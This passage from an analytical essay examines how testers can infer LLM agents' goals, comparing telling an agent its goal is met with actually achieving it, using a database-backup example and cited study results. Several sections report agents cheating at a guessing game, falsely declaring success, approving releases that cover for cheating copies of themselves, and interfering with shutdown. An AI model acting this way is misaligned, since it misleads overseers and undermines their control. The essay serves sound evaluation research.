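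The records of Claude Sonnet 4.6's runs suggest that it made most of its needless edits because it hadn't recognised that the bug was gone. Scoring these edits as a goal probe would instead imply that the agents often weren't trying to get the bug fixed. Sonnet 4.6 had recognised that the bug was gone in 90.8 per cent of the runs where it left the code alone, but in only 25.7 per cent of the runs where it edited the code. These figures are approximate, because another model classified the runs and sometimes disagreed with human readers.

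In the remaining quarter, the agent knew that the bug was gone but edited the code anyway. Two changes to the instructions help explain why.

| Instructions | Sonnet 4.6 realises the bug is gone | Sonnet 4.6 leaves the code alone | GPT-5.4 mini leaves the code alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug report only | 68.0% | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 79.5% | 65.5% | 47.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, and make no changes if it is gone | 81.0% | 80.5% | 88.5% |

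Getting Sonnet 4.6 to check more often made almost no difference until the instructions also allowed it to do nothing. Gloaguen and colleagues conclude that the problem is what the agent counts as success, probably because nearly all its training tasks required a change. This could mean that producing a patch is one of its goals, or that it thinks the user wants a patch, since a bug report implies there is something to fix. Permission to do nothing would help in either case, so the experiment doesn't show which is true.

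The agent also needs an easy way to check that the bug is already fixed. When Gloaguen and colleagues deleted the project's history and made Sonnet 4.6 install the software it needed to run tests, it left the code alone in 50 per cent of cases, down from 65, even though the bug was just as thoroughly fixed as before.

Stopping also doesn't prove that an agent has checked the outcome. In another 150 cases, the code contained an attempted fix that had left the bug in place. Sonnet 4.6 made no changes in 70.7 per cent of these cases and GPT-5.4 mini in 77.3 per cent. With explicit permission to stop, the figures rose to 81.3 and 93.6 per cent. A tester who plants a real backup should therefore also run a version with a corrupt one, to check whether the agent stops just because something looks like a backup.

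An agent can also repeat its own work. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026) had agents carry out a project step by step as a user asked for each part. Sometimes the user mentioned a finished step again, with a new order number but no request to redo it, and the agent was supposed to confirm that the step was done. The researchers varied how the agent received the record of finished steps, and counted the projects it completed without an error. These are the results for Qwen3-235B on ten-step projects.

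| How the agent learned what was done | Without reasoning at each turn | With reasoning at each turn |
|---|---|---|
| From the conversation alone | 38% | 80% |
| From an accurate checklist | 55% | 80% |
| From a message stating what to do about the step | 84% | 88% |
| From the same message, with software refusing wrong actions | 98% | 95% |

In one run, the agent noted that the checklist marked a step as done, and then did it again. Zhang and colleagues found that agents tend to read a new mention of a finished step as a new instruction. An agent that repeats work has then misread what the user wants, and the repetition is little evidence of whether the agent cares about the result. The pattern was similar when the steps were real tool calls.

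The intervention in the bottom row changes what the agent's actions do, which no sentence can do. A tester who used it to test the agent's goal would have to count the agent's attempts to repeat the step, because the agent may still be trying even if the results don't show it.

### Changes while the agent is working

A tester may want to start with no backup, let the agent discover this, and then supply one. The problem is that the agent can keep relying on what it learned before the change. *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (Liu, Fang and Qian, 2026) gives an example in which an agent reads in a file that a shop offers free shipping on orders of 100 or more. Somebody then lowers the threshold in the file to 50. When asked about an order of 60, the agent relies on what it read earlier and says the order doesn't qualify.

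They built 40 tasks on this pattern. Each task began with a false sentence in a document, and the software restored the true sentence as soon as the agent had read the false one. The table gives the number of tasks each model answered correctly.

| What the agent received | Claude Sonnet 5 | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| No notice of the change | 20 | 15 | 24 |
| An alert that the file had changed | 26 | 23 | 31 |
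| The old and new text, which it had to view | 36 | 31 | 38 |
| A correction to its own record of the file | 40 | 40 | 40 |

All three models answered all 40 correctly when the documents were true from the start. An alert alone helped only a little, even though the agent could have opened the file again. An agent that has already found the folder empty will probably do the same and export the database after the backup has appeared.

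The method in the last row, which Liu and colleagues designed to keep agents up to date, replaces the outdated text in the agent's history or makes the agent reread the file. This is attractive for a goal probe because the outcome holds and the agent's record agrees with it, without anyone announcing it. But if the agent has already written that the folder is empty, that statement will contradict the corrected record, which could look suspicious.

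*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) lists missing a change as a general type of failure in long tasks, along with the reverse error, believing that a command worked when it didn't. The effects of a change may take time to appear. In *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (2026), altered information sometimes made no visible difference for several turns, until the agent needed it. A tester who checked straight after the change would have thought it had no effect. *When Nothing Announces the Change* (2026) includes a sensible control. An agent with a lasting memory works through six episodes, and the researchers alter the database after the third without telling the agent, but only in one of two groups of runs. Without the unaltered group, ordinary drift in the agent's behaviour could be mistaken for a response to the change.

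### Making the outcome impossible

A tester can also make an outcome impossible. An agent acting only to achieve that outcome should then stop or report the problem. One advantage of impossible tasks, according to *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026), a paper on agents that set up software, is that any reported success must involve an unintended shortcut.

*Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) removed capabilities that a task required and found that agents frequently kept working. Continuing until they failed used 2.3 to 5 times as much text as stopping early. In *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025), agents invented buttons that weren't on the screen, filled in the wrong fields, skipped steps or declared success too soon, even when the obstacle was plain from what they had read and they could have reported it.

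An agent that keeps trying may just not have understood its situation. If it has seen the obstacle and still falsely reports success, that is better evidence that it was working towards something other than the outcome, such as a report that looks finished. The tasks in both of these studies were impossible from the start. If a tester made a task impossible halfway through, she could compare the agent's behaviour before and after the change, but she would have to make sure that the agent noticed it.

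### Staged scenes and easier options

In one scenario of *Propensity Inference*, a model had to review records of tests on copies of itself and recommend against releasing the copies if it found cheating. Many models approved the release because they hadn't read all the records, so apparent cover-ups were often due to carelessness.

A simulated environment can also look staged. How theatrically a security alert was written strongly affected whether models dismissed it as spam. In one run, Claude Haiku 4.5 recognised a similar scenario as a test and refused to take part. The scoring counted this as misbehaviour because the model hadn't passed the alert on to a human. A more elaborate environment gives the model more to check, but it also contains more details that might reveal that it is staged.

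Revising a scenario until a model misbehaves can also distort later comparisons. Järviniemi and colleagues revised theirs this way because they saw almost no misbehaviour at first. Suppose a tester tries 20 versions of a scenario in which a model faces replacement, and keeps the one that produces the most misbehaviour. Some of that misbehaviour will be due to chance or to a quirk of that version's details. If she then removes the threat of replacement, misbehaviour will probably fall even if the threat didn't cause it, because almost any change would disrupt the chance combination of details she selected. To limit this, Järviniemi and colleagues tested their revisions on random combinations of features, not just on the one they expected to work best.

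Changing the state of the world also changes how much work the agent has to do. In Aditya and Gerson's number-guessing game, Kimi K2 Thinking cheated in 76.8 per cent of runs when 30 per cent of the feedback was wrong, but in only 8.1 per cent when the feedback was always right. A model that cheats in order to win could behave this way, but so could one that takes the easiest route, and *Model Incrimination* attributes the same model's shortcuts to a preference for less effort.

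The visible backup has the same weakness, since an agent that finds one can avoid the work of exporting by stopping. Arghal and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by including changes to their maze that left it equally difficult. Here, the tester could supply a backup file that takes as much work to verify as a new export would take to make. An agent that verifies the file and then doesn't export has not simply chosen the easier option.

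## When telling and doing give the same evidence about goals

A sentence in the prompt and a file in a folder both reach an agent as text, and its goal affects what it does next by way of what it makes of that text. If telling and doing leave the agent in the same state of mind, they should therefore lead to the same behaviour. We can write the agent's chance of exporting the database as:

P(export) = f(G, B, R, S)

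G is the agent's goal, and B is what it believes about the backup and about what follows from having one. R is anything else the probe changes, such as what the user seems to want, and S is how strongly the agent suspects a test. The tester wants to learn about G, which neither probe is supposed to change. If B, R and S are the same after telling as after doing, then for any given G the agent is equally likely to export in both cases. Seeing the agent stop is then equally strong evidence about its goal in both cases.

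This requires five things:

- The agent accepts the tester's claim.
- The agent notices the real backup.
- It ends up with the same beliefs about the backup and its consequences either way.
- Neither probe affects its behaviour by some other route.
- It is equally suspicious of a test either way.

Ward and colleagues' equivalence theorem assumes that the agent finds out about the change. But an agent may not believe it when told that a backup exists, or may never see a backup that was actually made. In both cases B stays the same, and an agent that wants a backup still makes one.

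Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) proved a general version of this for unseen changes in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*. If two worlds differ but everything the agent can look up is the same in both, then any agent is equally likely in each world to act before it first asks the user a question. They also tested agents on requests such as cancelling a named customer's flight when two reservations matched the name. When the search returned one reservation with no sign of another, three of the newest models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, went ahead in 93 to 100 per cent of runs, about as often as when only one reservation existed. When the search also gave a count of two, they always looked at the second reservation and never went ahead.

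Having a fact in the text doesn't guarantee that a model notices it, though. Across 36 older models, agents went ahead in 54 per cent of runs when the result gave the number of reservations as two, but in only 20 per cent when it listed both reservations. Most of these models could state the count when asked, and most of those still went ahead in at least a quarter of runs.

Beliefs can also differ in their details. The sentence "A valid backup is already in the folder" doesn't specify how old the backup is. An agent could accept the sentence and still export because it assumes the backup is from last week, whereas a file with tonight's date would show that the backup is current.

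The remaining two conditions fail when a probe is fat-handed, meaning it changes something besides its target, or when it makes the agent suspicious. A sentence saying the goal is achieved may also sound like permission to stop, which a file found in a folder usually doesn't. An odd sentence can produce a false effect just by raising suspicion.

### Which probe is better

The argument for telling is that subjective intention depends on what the agent believes. Telling an agent that its goal is achieved is at least an attempt to change its beliefs, whereas a hidden backup leaves them unchanged. Zhao and colleagues prove that every agent responds to a hidden backup as it would to no backup, so its response can't distinguish one goal from another.

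A sentence can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues wrote in the system prompt that Google's Gemini was Qwen, a Chinese model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the idea. Telling it to pretend to be Qwen did not have the same effect, and neither did the far-fetched characters in a popular honesty test, which Gemini almost always abandoned when told to stop role-playing. The researchers conclude that the plain statement had probably changed what Gemini believed about itself.

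On the other hand, testers want to know what an agent will do when its actions have real consequences, and an agent with tools can check what people tell it. Zhao and colleagues ran the experiment that comes closest to comparing telling with doing. A user asked an agent to do something like delete a folder, and in some runs added that the folder was empty. The agent's search result showed whether that was true. These are the shares of runs in which the agent went ahead, averaged over 27 older models that reliably did so when the user's claim was true.

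| | Folder is empty | Folder contains one item |
|---|---|---|
| User says nothing about it | 83% | 67% |
| User says that it is empty | 95% | 28% |

The false claim made the agents much less likely to delete the folder than no claim did. If they had simply believed the user, they would have deleted it about as often in both columns of the bottom row. Zhao and colleagues infer that the agents treated the claim as something to check. The effect depends on the claim, however. When the user said that there was only one matching reservation and the search showed a count of two, the rate at which agents went ahead rose from 65 to 78 per cent.

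An agent has more reason to check before deleting something than before accepting that its work is already done, so these figures may overstate how often agents would check a claim about a backup. But Zhao and colleagues argue that agents ought to check any such claim if they can, and the newest models never acted on a false one. As agents get better at checking, testers will learn less from false claims that agents can check.

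The argument for telling an agent that its goal is achieved, rather than achieving it, is sound when the change would be hidden from the agent. But it carries little weight if the change is a backup that the agent opens and tests, because the test changes the agent's beliefs at least as reliably as a sentence does. Telling still has an advantage for outcomes the agent can't inspect.

### Telling and doing in one experiment

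Drug researchers also have to separate what they give people from what they tell them. Enck, Klosterhalfen and Zipfel (2011), in *Novel study designs to investigate the placebo response*, describe a method long used in studies of caffeine, nicotine and alcohol. Researchers give half the participants the drug and half a placebo, then misinform half of each group about which one they took. They can then measure the drug's effect without expectation in people who took the drug but think it was a placebo, and the effect of expectation alone in people who took the placebo but think it was the drug.

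A tester can do the same with the backup if she puts the file where the agent will look. The backup can affect the agent only if the agent reads about it, whereas a drug can work on people who don't know they have taken it.

Suppose an agent exports the database in 90 per cent of runs when it believes there is no backup and in 10 per cent when it believes there is one. If a backup exists and nobody mentions it, the agent finds it in 90 per cent of runs. If the tester says there is a backup, the agent believes her without checking in 40 per cent of runs and looks carefully in the other 60 per cent.

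| Share of runs in which it exports | No backup in the folder | Backup in the folder |
|---|---|---|
| Not told | 90% | 18% |
| Told | 58% | 10% |

Doing without telling lowers the rate by 72 points, to 18, and telling without doing lowers it by 32, to 58. The two rates would be equal if the probes gave the same evidence, but they differ because this agent usually checks. The effects also can't simply be added, since 72 and 32 come to more than 90, so the tester can't work out the bottom right figure from the other three and has to run that version too.

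The tester can also use the bottom row to work out how often the agent checked the folder, without asking it. The agent receives identical text in both of those versions until it looks in the folder, so the 48-point gap must come from runs in which it looked. The whole range, from 90 per cent down to 10, is 80 points, and dividing 48 by 80 gives 60 per cent, the share of runs in which it checked.

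She can then compare the other 40 per cent with a direct test of whether the agent accepted the sentence, such as asking how much disk space the folder uses. If the agent includes the backup in its answer much less than 40 per cent of the time, it probably stopped in some runs because it took the sentence as a hint.

### Five agents

The next table gives the expected behaviour of five kinds of agent, assuming that each is consistent and notices any real backup.

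| Agent | Not told, no backup | Told, no backup | Not told, backup | Told, backup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants a backup to exist and trusts the claim | Exports | Stops | Stops | Stops |
| Wants a backup to exist but distrusts the claim | Exports | Checks, then exports | Stops | Checks, then stops |
| Takes the claim as an order to stop | Exports | Stops | Exports | Stops |
| Wants to have made the backup itself | Exports | Exports | Exports | Exports |
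| Follows the steps listed in its instructions | Exports | Exports | Exports | Exports |

A tester who only tells the agent about a backup can't distinguish the trusting agent from the one that treats her statement as an order, although only one of them cares about backups. If she counts exports and ignores checks, she also can't distinguish the distrustful agent from the two that export whatever happens. The trusting and distrustful agents have the same goal, but this test gives them different verdicts and groups each with agents that have different goals.

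A tester who only puts a backup in the folder can't tell the trusting agent from the distrustful one, but this doesn't matter because they have the same goal. She also can't tell apart the three agents that don't have that goal. Running all four versions separates every pair except the agent that wants to have made the backup and the agent that follows the listed steps. To separate those two, she could delete the export step from the list but keep the request for a backup. Only the agent that wants to have made the backup should then still export.

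Other agents could produce the same patterns. One that prefers to do less work can behave like the trusting agent, and another might export every time by mistake. *LAMB* (2026), a paper on language model agents in long tasks, lists "repeated operation" as one of five kinds of wasted action. The agent brings about an effect that it has already achieved and that still holds, such as reheating something that is already hot. An agent that does this may have no further goal.

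### Beliefs and goals are unknown together

Suppose an agent thinks there is a probability p that a valid backup exists. Having a backup is worth v to it, and exporting costs it c. Another export helps only if there isn't a backup yet, so the agent exports when:

(1 − p) × v > c

Now compare two agents that each lose 1 unit of utility by exporting. A backup is worth 4 units to the first and 20 to the second. The first stops once it is more than 75 per cent sure that a backup exists, and the second stops only above 95 per cent. If the tester's sentence leaves both 90 per cent sure, the first stops and the second, which values the backup five times as much, makes another. A simple reading of the probe would misjudge which agent cares more about the backup. A real backup that both agents open and restore could make them 99 per cent sure, and then both would stop.

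The formula also shows why behaviour alone can't settle the question. An agent that is 90 per cent sure and values the backup at 20 gains 2 from exporting, and so does an agent that is 50 per cent sure and values it at 4.

Economists have the same difficulty with people. *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (2022) describes a wife who privately gives her husband a 10 per cent chance of recovering. An economist might try to discover this figure by offering her bets on his recovery, but money may be worth more to her in one case than in the other, so her choices reflect both her belief and her needs. According to *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021), any belief can fit a person's choices if the economist is free to assume what that person values in each case. Proposed solutions therefore also rely on data other than choices.

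Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, split an agent into a reward function, which represents what it wants, and a planner, which turns wants into actions and includes all the agent's mistakes and false beliefs. They proved the broader result that, for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. For example, an agent that makes backups may want them and plan well, or it may want to avoid them and plan so badly that it always makes them.

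Watching the agent in more situations doesn't help, since the proof already assumes that the observer knows what the agent would do in every situation. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help either, because swapping both the goal and the planner for their opposites adds almost nothing to the length of the description, and one of the simplest explanations is that the agent wants to do exactly what it does. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need "normative assumptions" about what agents are likely to want and how rational they are, and that observation alone can't provide these assumptions.

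In a follow-up, *Large language models can provide “normative assumptions” for learning human preferences*, Armstrong discusses an objection from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Garry Kasparov won a game against the computer Deep Blue in 1997, and nobody would think he had been trying to lose. Armstrong replies that he has tried to lose at chess to his young daughter and failed. The moves could be the same in both cases, and only the context shows which explanation is sensible.

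The proof shouldn't worry testers as much as it first seems to, because they are choosing among a short list of ordinary explanations, like the five agents in the table, all of which assume a fairly competent agent. That assumption is reasonable for current models and rules out the agent that hates backups and keeps making them, but it doesn't rule out different combinations of p and v.

Agreement between telling and doing doesn't guarantee that agents with the same goal will respond to a probe in the same way. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) imagine a medical AI that chooses between two treatments and has correctly learned how well each one works. Doctors then want to use it for patients whose blood pressure another drug holds fixed. The AI might have either of two causal models that both fit everything observed so far. With blood pressure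 fixed, the treatments have success rates of 20 and 80 per cent in one model, and 80 and 40 per cent in the other. The AI has the same goal in both cases but would choose opposite treatments. So even when telling and doing agree, a surprising response may come from the agent's beliefs about how the world works rather than from its goal.

The tester can fill in one of the missing numbers by independently checking what the agent believes. Suppose the agent wants a backup and she establishes that it is 90 per cent sure one exists. If it exports anyway, then by the formula it must value having a backup more than ten times as much as avoiding the export. If it stops, it values a backup less than that. Without the check, she can't infer from either result how much the agent cares about the backup.

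Drug trials include checks on whether participants believed what they were told. *Drug\*placebo interaction effect may bias clinical trials interpretation* reports a trial of hydroxyzine in which researchers misled some participants about what they had taken. Afterwards, 91 per cent said they had believed the information when they took the pill, and 80 per cent said they had believed it throughout. Enck and colleagues warn that belief is difficult to establish before such an experiment, and that asking afterwards may introduce bias. Testers of language models can largely avoid these problems by copying a run just before the agent decides, asking the copy what it believes and letting the original continue.

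The model's answers are themselves only behaviour. Smith and colleagues think questioning a model is often enough if its answers stay consistent when the wording changes, but not if the model is lying consistently. They add that testers must check beliefs instilled by training in the same way as any others. A question about disk space is a good choice because an agent has little to gain from answering it falsely, whatever its goal.

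### Goals that are never finished

Suppose the company asks the agent to keep a usable backup in the folder at all times. Having a valid backup tonight doesn't complete that task, whether the backup is really there or the agent has only been told it is. The agent may skip tonight's export, but it has good reason to check again tomorrow or set up a scheduled job. A tester who saw it still working could wrongly conclude that it didn't care about the backup it already had.

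The tester has to guarantee an outcome of this kind for as long as the agent cares about it, which may not be long. Ward and colleagues describe a robot that resists being switched off so that it can fetch some coffee. The tester would only need to guarantee that nobody will switch it off before the coffee arrives. If the goal has no end date, the tester could install a job that makes a backup every night. The agent could read the job's settings and past record, but it could only predict whether the job will run next month. A real job is better evidence than a sentence about one, but neither lets the agent check the outcome itself, so doing loses much of its advantage over telling.

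Staying in operation is also a goal that is never finished, and safety testers particularly want to detect it. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest an approach that needs no permanent guarantee. They imagine a model that interferes with its own shutdown less often than other models do. It may care less about surviving, or it may have become less willing to interfere with anything people have set up. If it is only less willing to interfere, it might still protect itself from a threat that doesn't look like a shutdown.

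They propose comparing how often a model tries to interfere when interfering could change the outcome with how often it tries when it couldn't. A model that interferes to survive has no reason to try when trying is useless. The tester then only has to convince the model that one action won't work, rather than that it is permanently safe. In their own experiments, though, they couldn't confirm that the model believed even this.

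### Outcomes wanted for several reasons

In another example from Ward and colleagues, Alice donates to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to reduce her tax bill. None of these reasons alone would be enough to make her donate. Suppose each benefit is worth 4 to her and the donation costs her 5. The tester guarantees some of the benefits whether or not she donates.

| Benefits Alice gets anyway | What donating adds | Cost | Does she donate? |
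|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 5 | Yes |
| One | 8 | 5 | Yes |
| Two | 4 | 5 | No |
| All three | 0 | 5 | No |

As with the two deaths at the lunch table, fixing one outcome at a time would make it look as if Alice had no reason to act. Definition 6 covers such cases, but Ward and colleagues admit that testing every set of outcomes is infeasible. They therefore take the CoinRun agent's indifference to the coin to show only that getting the coin was not by itself a sufficient reason for running to the end of the level.

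With five possible reasons, there are 32 combinations to test. Writing 32 prompts is easier than building 32 sandboxes, which favours telling. But each added reassurance has its own side effects, and almost any model would become suspicious if told that it has a valid backup, a satisfied reviewer and a secure future. A sensible compromise is to use prompts to find a combination that seems to matter, then build a sandbox for that one.

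Even then, an agent that stops when it finds a backup may have wanted either the file itself or the ability to restore the data. Compagno proposes breaking the link between such outcomes. In his sport example, he supposes that people who exercise on a diet without protein would still lose weight but wouldn't get fit. The tester could similarly make every export produce a file that nobody can restore, and make sure the agent knows this. If the agent exports anyway, it wasn't doing so to protect the data.
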